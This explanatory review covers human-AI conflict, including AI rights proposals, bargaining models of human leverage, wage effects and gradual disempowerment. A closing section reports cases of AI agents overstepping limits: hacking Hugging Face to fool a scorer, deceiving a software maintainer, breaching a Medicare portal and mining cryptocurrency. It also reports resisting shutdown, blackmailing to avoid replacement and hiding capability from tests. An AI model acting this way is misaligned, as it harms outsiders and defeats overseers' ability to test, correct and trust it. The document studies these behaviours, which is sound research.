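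In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, Steve Newman objects that the model's simplifying assumptions fail with strong AI. One assumption that clearly could fail is that neither trading partner can turn the resources the other needs to survive into more workers like itself. A country that imports shoes usually cannot do this to the country that makes them, but an AI with enough chips and electricity could. Trade is therefore a better reason for peace while chips are scarce, as memory chips are now, than after machines can make them in any quantity.

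### Whether rights would make AI too strong

An AI that could own property could become rich and spend its money on weapons, political influence or research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model an AI of moderate power will almost certainly fight if it has no rights, so giving it rights would at worst delay the war.

A delay could still be disastrous if the AI used it to become unbeatable. Suppose people have a 50% chance of winning a war today but no chance later. If war is certain without rights, people should grant rights as long as the chance of a lasting peace is above 50%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20%, people have a 90% chance of avoiding defeat without granting them, so the chance of a lasting peace with rights would have to be above 90%. The reply therefore depends on the prediction that war is nearly certain without rights, which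 is largely an assumption of their game.

To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and privacy. They would also attach duties to the rights they granted. An AI might have to keep records of how it used its computers and get human oversight before improving itself, and the law could forbid it from buying weapons or political influence. Rights would make these duties easier to enforce, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose. A court could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, as it might a dishonest lawyer. Penalties would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, since the violation might do no immediate harm.

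Such rules seem necessary if AIs are to own property, but they would be hard to enforce. An AI could pay a company in another country to do the forbidden research. For an AI whose goals required rapid growth, the rules would also weaken the incentive for peace that the rights were meant to create.

### Whether the law would bind either side

Courts can enforce a duty only against someone they can overpower. Salib and Goldstein compare this problem to one in international relations, where realists think states obey international law only when it suits them. They answer that human law would still matter because it coordinates the people who deal with AIs. Few judges would enforce an AI's contract if written law called the AI property, and few companies would give an outdated model its own bank account unless the law required it.

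They also suggest granting rights before AIs are strong enough to fight. People could still force such systems to work for nothing, so giving up that advantage would be good evidence that people meant to cooperate. A later, stronger AI would then have less reason to fear an attack. They suggest giving an AI these rights once it could use them to its own benefit, a limit similar to the one for children, whose contracts courts usually won't enforce.

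This answer is reasonable for the human side of the bargain, but it does not explain what would make a stronger AI keep its side. Salib and Goldstein rely on the AI's self-interest, and they accept that private rights will do little good once the AI has nothing more to gain from people.

In arguing for early rights, they say that granting them too soon carries little risk, because people would unite to override the rights if an AI did something terrible. But if people could withdraw rights so easily, a peaceful AI would have reason to doubt their promise, since it might lose its own rights because of another AI's crime.

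The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries about the opposite problem, that people would be unable to withdraw the rights. In a *Guardian* interview quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, he called giving AIs rights a huge mistake. He said the most advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. The essay, updated in January 2026, replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's.

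The reply is correct about law in general, but a dangerous AI might not leave a court time to strike the balance. A law could instead let people switch the AI off at once, as long as they kept a copy and justified the decision afterward. That would preserve people's main protection while making a shutdown less final for the AI. The AI would still have to trust that somebody would switch it back on.

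### Letting an AI leave its owner

Matthew Barnett, who has argued for granting AIs freedom, wrote in August 2024 that Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his thoughts about governing AI. If freedom lets an AI stop working for its maker, it goes further than a right to make contracts. The argument for it is that an AI that can legally leave has less reason to escape or fight. For example, the AI that its company planned to delete on Friday could rent computers elsewhere and pursue its goals there, while the company used its own data center for the new model.

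Companies would have less reason to spend billions of dollars training an AI that was free to leave. The law might let them recover their costs from its later earnings, much as lenders recover student loans. But freedom would also let a misaligned AI work toward its goals with nobody in charge of it. That may be safe if its goals are modest and it needs others' cooperation, but freedom could help an AI with an insatiable goal prepare for a war it expected to win.

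A free AI would also have to earn enough to rent the computers it runs on. If newer models did the same work for less, an old one might not earn enough, and it would stop running just as if its owner had deleted it. An AI facing this would still have the motive to fight that freedom was supposed to remove. People could guarantee every AI a minimum of computing time, but that would be a gift rather than a trade, so the AI would again have to trust them to keep giving it.

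## What humans would keep once AI no longer needs them

People could lose much of what they have to AI even if there is no war and no one breaks the law. Most models of bargaining between humans and AI are used to determine whether both sides would prefer a deal to a fight. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful deal would leave people as well off as they were before AI existed.

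A deal can be better than a fight and still be a bad one. A shopkeeper who earns $100 a day and pays a gang $60 of it is better off than if the gang burned down the shop, but worse off than before the gang arrived. A side's *disagreement point* is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. A rational side refuses any deal that gives it less than its disagreement point, but it may have to accept less than it had before the two sides met.

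Mohseni borrows the word *mutualism* from biology for a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AI will always have such a relationship, because each will need the other. Mohseni argues that the relationship would not last if AI stopped needing people and did not care about them.

### How much an AI would leave people

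In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and *x* is the *human share*. AI also makes those resources *s* times as productive for people, for example by growing more food on each hectare. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), so each extra bit of resources helps people less than the one before.

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.632. With AI, their welfare is the same when *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need only 10% of them to be as well off as before.

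AI's *independence* is the share of its output that it could still produce without human help. People have *leverage* over an AI if it depends on them, or if they can impose a cost on it when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures that cost as a share of the AI's full output. The main result is that an AI that does not care about people will leave them better off than before only if

(1 − independence) + cost > 1/*s*.

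Suppose there are 100 power stations and people need 10 of them. Each station gives the AI one unit of output if people help it. If the AI is 70% independent, meaning it produces 70% as much without people's help, it gets 90 units by leaving them 10 stations and keeping their help, but only 70 by taking all 100 and working alone. It would give up as many as 30 stations to keep their help. An AI that is 95% independent can produce 95 units alone, so it would rather take everything. But if people could destroy 8 of those units, it would be left with 87 and would do better to leave them the 10 stations.

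The AI's capability doesn't affect the part about dependence, because a more capable AI produces more both with and without human help. But greater capability can weaken the threat of damage. If the AI learned to get 100 times as much from each station, 8 units would be only 0.08% of its output.

Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. AI's dependence on people will shrink if AI and robots can do all human work, including making chips, but it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing. The leverage people get from being able to damage AI may not shrink either. If people can destroy a tenth of an AI's computers, it loses about a tenth of its output however productive those computers are. This leverage disappears only if AI gets better at protecting its machines or spreading them out.

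People may not get a good deal even if they have enough leverage to make one possible. An AI that can dictate terms will leave them only enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose *s* is 10, people can keep the chip factories and power lines running on 5% of the resources, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half of their earlier welfare. Even an AI that depended on them completely could then offer them only 5%, and they would accept. Their welfare would be 0.393, or 62% of what it was before AI.

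Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that AI could make people worse off well before it stopped needing them.

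### When people have no leverage left

A fully independent AI that people cannot harm has no selfish reason to leave them anything, but it might still leave them something because it cares about them. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, and its own goal a weight of 1 − *a*. Its capability *K* is the output it could get from all the resources.

Leaving people the share they need takes *K*/*s* away from the AI's output and gives them a welfare of 0.632. The AI thinks this worthwhile only if 0.632*a* is more than (1 − *a*)*K*/*s*, which means that

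*a* > *K* / (*K* + 0.632*s*).

Mohseni proves that this is a lower bound for any method of bargaining. An AI that can dictate terms needs to care somewhat more about people, because it will stop giving them resources once the next bit is worth more to it than to them.

| AI capability (*K*) | Productivity of human-held resources (*s*) | Lower bound on care | Care needed if the AI dictates terms |
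|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If *s* stays at 10 while the AI becomes more capable, the lower bound approaches 1, which is perfect care. The bound stays at about 0.61 if *s* always equals *K*, and at 0.94 if *s* is always a tenth of *K*.

These numbers depend on the units. Counting the AI's output in hundreds turns a *K* of 100 into 1 and lowers the bound from 0.94 to 0.14, although the AI hasn't changed. Mohseni therefore relies only on the direction of change, which is the same in any fixed units.

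We can avoid the problem by measuring care as the value an AI puts on restoring people's earlier welfare, relative to the value it puts on using all the resources for its own goal. By the same formula, this ratio has to be more than 1/*s*. With *s* = 10, that is 10%, however capable the AI is. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that caring a billionth as much might be enough fits this measure, because sparing people would take so little from an AI with the resources of space.

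Mohseni's claim that an AI would need almost perfect care depends on two assumptions. One is that extra resources keep gaining value faster for the AI than for people, as they might if the AI had an insatiable goal. The other is that the AI's concern for people doesn't grow to match. When Mohseni repeated the tests with a goal whose value did not rise with capability, no combination required care of 0.9 or more.

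People may also want the power to correct an AI, and even an AI with a limited goal would accept this only if it cared about their welfare. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and full control would give them a 50% chance of changing the AI's goal. An AI that was fully achieving its goal would have to give human welfare a weight of at least 0.5 to accept full human control. If better oversight raised the chance to 90%, the minimum weight would rise to 0.64, because the AI would expect to lose more.

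### Stopping while people still can

If people expect worse terms from a stronger AI, they may prefer to halt its development and keep the deal they have. This is a milder form of the motive for a preventive attack. Both sides could be better off if development continued and they divided the gains, but a much stronger AI might not keep a promise to share them.

Care does not always solve this problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI grows from a capability of 2 to 100. If it doesn't care about people, they halt its development in 65% of the later situations he considers, even though both sides lose by it. If *a* is 0.8, the share rises to 86%. At that level of care, the early AI leaves people all the resources, so they have more to lose from a successor that cares just as much but gets far more from each resource. The share of situations in which people halt development falls to 43% when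 *a* is 0.99, and to zero at 0.998.

A binding promise would help more, and people have the best chance of getting one before AI becomes independent. After that, they would have to bargain for one from a weaker position.

People also have to know when to stop, and a capable AI may hide its ability from them. Suppose they will halt any AI that they know to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to an AI and tests expose half of all attempts to hide ability, hiding gains it 5 on average, so it is better off hiding whenever the drawbacks of doing so are less than 5. Mohseni shows that an AI that cares about people has the same incentive as one that doesn't. A low test score would therefore be poor evidence that an AI is weak, and finding that it had hidden its ability would be no evidence that it had bad intentions.

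This result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common, since people would otherwise distrust low scores as well. It also assumes that even a caring AI would rather keep running than let people decide with full information. An AI that valued honesty enough would reveal its ability and accept the halt. But people could not count on that, so Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

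### Which AI systems would spread

The discussion so far has treated AI as a single party, but companies copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time. Suppose one variant leaves 10% of its resources to people and another keeps everything. If each grows in proportion to what it keeps, the second outgrows the first unless something holds it back.

Mohseni calls any loss a misaligned variant suffers for its behavior a *sanction*, whether it comes from a monitor, a developer or a customer who leaves. If monitors catch the selfish variant 30% of the time and take half its resources, it loses 15% on average, more than the 10% it gains by being selfish, so it dies out. If they catch it only 10% of the time, it loses 5% on average, so it takes over.

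When AIs monitor one another, a small difference in the initial share of selfish variants can determine whether they take over. Suppose the chance of detection is 30% when all the AIs are honest, and falls in proportion as selfish variants replace them. The selfish variants die out if they start as less than a third of the population, but take over if they start as more. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

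One generous AI could not protect people for long either. If several AIs care about human welfare, each would prefer that another provide the resources for it, and the ones that give the most grow the slowest. This result depends on resources driving growth, which may not be the case while people choose which systems to copy.

### What human work would be worth

Competition among people can destroy their leverage even over an AI that needs them. If an AI needs technicians and several identical groups can supply them, the groups will undercut one another until none earns more than it would without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere.

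Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of people control the computing that the AI depends on. This minority stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if it doesn't care about them at all. For everyone else to do the same, the AI needs a care level of 0.81 when it is only half independent. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Control of chips could therefore protect humanity's leverage while leaving most people without any.

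Korinek and Suh (2024) find a similar pattern in wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide jobs into small tasks, which machines take over starting with those that need the least computing. Automation at first raises wages, because machines produce more and only people can do the remaining tasks. Later, wages fall as workers crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only as much as the equipment that could replace her.

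In Korinek and Suh's model, if automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three, while economic growth approaches 18% a year. Their formulas and starting values imply a final wage about 64% below the initial one.

Wages could keep rising if there were always enough tasks that machines couldn't do, or that people chose to reserve for humans, such as the work of priests and judges. But a fixed supply of land or minerals would make wages less secure. In Korinek and Suh's model, when such a resource accounted for a tenth of production, wages peaked after about 10 years, even though machines never took over every task.

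Restrepo seems more hopeful in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He also concludes that workers will earn the value of the computing that could replace them, and that their share of total income will approach zero. Yet he proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing and human skill were the only scarce inputs. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what people used to produce.

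The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which computers do none of the work, while Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of the tasks. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation is the same as with no automation. Wages could therefore fall by more than half from today's level without contradicting Restrepo.

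Restrepo's proof fails if production also needs scarce land or energy. People in the zone without AGI would need fields and electricity, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for both. Restrepo expects AI to limit this problem by helping to expand the supply.

Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers how AGI could push them below what people need to stay alive. Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to become much better off as their wages collapse, partly because of income from investments. That essay appeared on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in a hopeful conclusion.

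People without investments would depend on investors, or on a government that taxes investors. Everyone would depend on laws that protect property and guarantee pensions. Mohseni asks who would enforce such laws against an AI that people could neither harm nor do without. If another AI enforced them, people's protection would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

### Losing influence without a fight

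*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI tried to seize power. These systems serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to produce much of what ordinary people want. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

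A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens much less. Voters could try to protect their jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on changing the law. In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable but decide less and less. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford food or housing in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

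In this account, no one tries to disempower anyone, so there is no conflict, but people could still end up as powerless as if they had lost one. A conflict would begin only if people resisted by force.

There is some evidence for the part about governments. Mohseni cites research on oil and democracy to support the claim that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive such a change. Norway still needs its people to work, though, and we can't yet observe what happens in a state that doesn't.

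*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a large assumption, because a slow decline gives people years to notice it, and a society with failing institutions may not be able to keep building better AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply to the first point that a company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. They argue convincingly about which way the incentives push, but they don't estimate how fast or how far people would lose influence.

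### An AI that leaves people alone

The main objection to Mohseni's gloomier conclusion is that an AI that needs nothing from people may have no reason to bother them. This contradicts his assumption that people lose something if the two sides reach no agreement. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get all it wants without touching what people have, the mutualism would end but people would keep the standard of living they had before AI.

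Barnett defends a related view in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If the law let it own property, it would do better to buy or make paperclips than to steal them, because stealing would risk deactivation. Barnett thinks that under suitable laws, most misaligned AIs would have no compelling reason to harm people.

In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes objected that an AI that wants more will look for ways around any legal limit. Barnett answered with the paperclip example and added that people with different goals mostly live in peace because of the incentives they face. Byrnes replied that AIs don't get sick, so a pandemic might benefit many of them, and they might think starting one is worth the risk of getting caught. Barnett's example depends on people having leverage over the AI through the threat of deactivation,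 so it gives little reassurance about an AI that people can no longer deactivate.

An AI could also take what people need without harming anyone on purpose, by paying more for it. Suppose people earn 100 units of income and spend a tenth of it on all 20 terawatts of the world's energy. Later, their income has doubled to 200, the energy supply has grown to 100 terawatts, and AI systems earn 9,800. If people and AI systems each spend a tenth of their income on energy, people can afford only 2 terawatts. They would have to heat their homes, travel and grow food on a tenth of the energy they used before, despite having twice the income.

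*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* mentions a human precedent from the late 1800s, when farmland in India was used to grow cash crops for distant buyers. This is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions, and it didn't require the buyers to wish the victims any harm.

Being outbid therefore answers the objection if the AI wants more of the same land or energy and the supply cannot keep up, but not if the AI has a limited goal or gets its energy from somewhere people don't. The effect on people also depends on what they own. Restrepo points out that people own land and other scarce resources as well as their labor, and that the total income from all of these would rise even if wages fell. A farmer with her own fields and solar panels could refuse to sell, or sell at a very high price. A family that rents an apartment and buys its electricity would have no land or energy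 to sell and would face the same higher prices.

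## What AI systems have done so far

Arguments about who would start a conflict mostly concern AI systems that do not exist yet. But in 2025 and 2026, AI systems broke into computers, tried to deceive strangers and evaded shutdown, sometimes in simulations and sometimes on the live internet. None tried to disable or overpower humanity, so no large conflict resulted. But the cases show how an AI system can come to act against people.

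For each case, it helps to ask whether the AI or the people it acted against moved first, whether anyone had threatened the AI or told it to behave that way, and what it was trying to get. Its goal may have been neither survival nor resources.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. Each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into in the specified way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

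Some of the agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI let METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, read the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

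The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obtained its code without doing the exercise. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they already had.

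The agents attacked a company that had done nothing to them. They had been told to exploit only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as something "no human directed".

People had still made the incident more likely. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. The main model involved had also cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during training, and the training had reinforced this. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it gives its customers. It later found that its usual setup for ChatGPT can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer.

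The agents also took orders from one another. One agent recognized that its task did not cover an attack on an outside company, and paused. Another then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

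Little of this behavior looks like fear of being switched off. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early because that would send the others information about the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, some of the agents still running noted that their passwords had stopped working, then waited.

The agents showed more sign of the instrumental goals that Omohundro predicted in 2008. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own exercises and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists shared infrastructure and passwords among the agents' reasons for joining the attack. Their most common reason, though, was to learn about the scorer, and they gathered resources mostly as a way to pass a test.

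The evidence about motives has two weaknesses. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' reasoning, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR warns that the model may have described the agents' conduct too charitably. The investigation also stopped at July 13. Over the next six days, agents gained control of a group of research computers at OpenAI, and their motives for that may have been different.

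### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave seven models a similar hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at the challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

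In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 attempts, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

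Mythos 5 acted first in this case. Nobody had threatened it or told it to deceive anyone, though nobody had forbidden deception either. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the model also went beyond the test in some attempts where it had the instructions it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model in a simulation from the moment just before the attack to find out what it had understood. They edited its notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit order not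 to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was not real. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants, but a human who used one would have the same file. All the clearly bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

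They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

A low rate does not always mean that a model was unwilling. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. The more recent Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the results it was getting were made up, so it may have assumed that nobody could get hurt.

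### Other breaches

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent acted first in this case too, but the breach alone does not establish its motive. The agent could have been trying to finish an ordinary assignment or to collect data for some purpose of its own.

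People can also mislead an AI about what it is doing. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it. An agent in that position may attack a real company while doing what it believes people asked. It would still be acting first, but the attack would be weak evidence of hostile goals.

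### Whether AI systems resist being shut down

The agents at OpenAI and AISI were not facing deletion, so their behavior can't show what an AI would do to avoid it. Two experiments in 2025 added the threat of deletion.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave language models a series of simple problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the script. The highest rate was 97%, in a version of the test that explicitly forbade interference.

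When the researchers varied the wording, resistance depended on how clearly and strongly the instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown, and on whether they suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models also obeyed less often when the request to allow shutdown came in a developer's standing instructions than when it came in a user's message. That is odd, because developers generally train models to give standing instructions priority.

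The models may have been trying to follow orders rather than to survive. They had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have given the first order more weight. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro plainly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. This explanation works less well for models that kept interfering with the shutdown after a clear order not to.

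*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) acknowledges that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for 12 of the 13 models could just as well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes these results from the much larger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when that would cause a catastrophe. If a model gets around a shutdown script to answer another problem, we learn little about whether it would kill anyone to stay switched on.

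Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails the model read showed that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

The researchers then changed the possible causes one at a time. Many models still resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goal. In another scenario, some models leaked company secrets because the company's plans conflicted with their goal, although nobody intended to replace them. With neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, the harmful behavior almost disappeared. Telling the models directly not to do such things made the behavior rarer but did not end it.

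These comparisons are the best experimental evidence that a threat from people can make an AI act against them, because the researchers controlled the threat. The results also agree with Saklakov's model, in which an AI has a much stronger reason to fight when shutdown is certain than when the risk is vague.

### Whether the models were playing a part

Language models are trained on text that includes many stories in which a cornered machine fights back, and the blackmail scenario resembles these stories. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the threat and the executive's secret close together, which may have led models to assume they should use the secret. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

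Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it stated that it thought the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the simplest version of this objection, that the model was acting out a story for the researchers' benefit, since one would then expect more blackmail when it stated that it was in a test. But a model can follow a familiar story without identifying it as fiction, and its stated beliefs may not drive its behavior.

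An AI that is playing a part can still do harm. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a "persona", but its attack was real. Whether an AI is playing a part matters more for predicting when it would attack. An AI that resists shutdown to protect a goal should resist whenever that would work. One that is imitating a story might resist only when its situation resembles the story, and a change of wording could be enough to stop it.

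Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, a large improvement on the earlier rate of 96%. But the scenario had become famous by then, and the AISI results suggest that newer Claude models are better at recognizing when they are being tested. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025.

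### Whether AI systems fight or steal for resources

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put language models into a small simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s computer model in which agents live by gathering sugar from a grid. In their version, each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack other agents. The researchers did not tell the agents to put survival first.

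When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents run by the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. In another version, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a deadly poison zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33% because many agents turned back to avoid dying.

The change from sharing to attacking is consistent with scarcity causing conflict. But the agents needed energy to stay alive, so the experiment can't separate a wish for resources from a wish to survive. A version in which agents only lost points when they ran out of energy would help separate them. The victims were also other simulated agents, and attacking was one of the few moves the game offered. Many people would attack in such a game without being dangerous outside it.

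One case outside a simulation involved ROME, a model that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and elsewhere trained to carry out long tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the activity to the agent. It had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. None of its prompts included instructions to do either. Wang and colleagues call these actions side effects of training an agent by trial and error while letting it use tools freely.

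ROME took computing power that people were using, though no one had ordered or threatened it, which makes this the most direct real example of an AI competing with its makers over a resource. Its reason for doing so is much less clear. Mining cryptocurrency took processors away from the training that was making ROME more capable, so it would have been a poor way to gain capability. Wang and colleagues also don't establish that ROME had any plan for the money. A model that tries out many actions during training might start mining simply because mining is a common use of stolen processors in the text it has learned from.

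### Finishing the task as a motive

| Case | Who acted first | Instructions and threats | What the AI seems to have sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | AI agents | Told to use one specified weakness only; no threat of deletion | A passing score, with passwords and access as means |
| **Medicare portal** | An AI agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| **AISI's test** | Mythos 5, in most cases | No order to deceive and none against it; no threat | To finish the challenge |
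| **Palisade's test** | People, by announcing a shutdown | Told to finish the problems and, in many versions, to allow the shutdown | To finish the problems, or to stay switched on |
| **Agentic Misalignment** | People, by planning a replacement or opposing the AI's goal | A threat, a conflict of goals, or both | To avoid replacement, or to protect its goal |
| **Sugarscape-style world** | AI agents, against one another | No order to attack; death if energy ran out | Energy and survival |
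| **ROME** | An AI agent | No order and no threat | Computing power, for an unclear purpose |

The Hugging Face case and the British test are evidence against the idea that an AI would strike only if people attacked or provoked it. In both, agents acted first against outsiders who had no plans to harm them. The agents had an assignment that they could not complete, or thought they could not, and they saw other people's computers as a way to complete it. Neither fear of a shutdown nor a shortage of energy was necessary for them to act.

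Treating finishing a task as a separate motive seems more accurate than counting passwords and information as resources. This motive might be easier to deal with than fear or an insatiable goal, because people can stop setting impossible tasks and can reward an AI for reporting that it is stuck. A shortage of energy would be much harder to remove. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report when they are stuck.

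By contrast, AI systems have tried to avoid shutdown mainly in experiments where researchers created the threat. This may mean that the behavior is rare, or only that companies seldom tell a working agent that they are about to delete it. An agent with a long-running job and access to its company's email could learn of such a plan without being told.

### Why the cases do not give the odds of a war

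A test measures how often an AI misbehaves in a situation that researchers chose. To know how often it would misbehave in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often such situations arise. Suppose an AI attacks outsiders in 60% of a certain kind of difficult hacking task. In a million tasks, we would expect about 600 attacks if one task in a thousand is of that kind, but less than one if only one in a million is.

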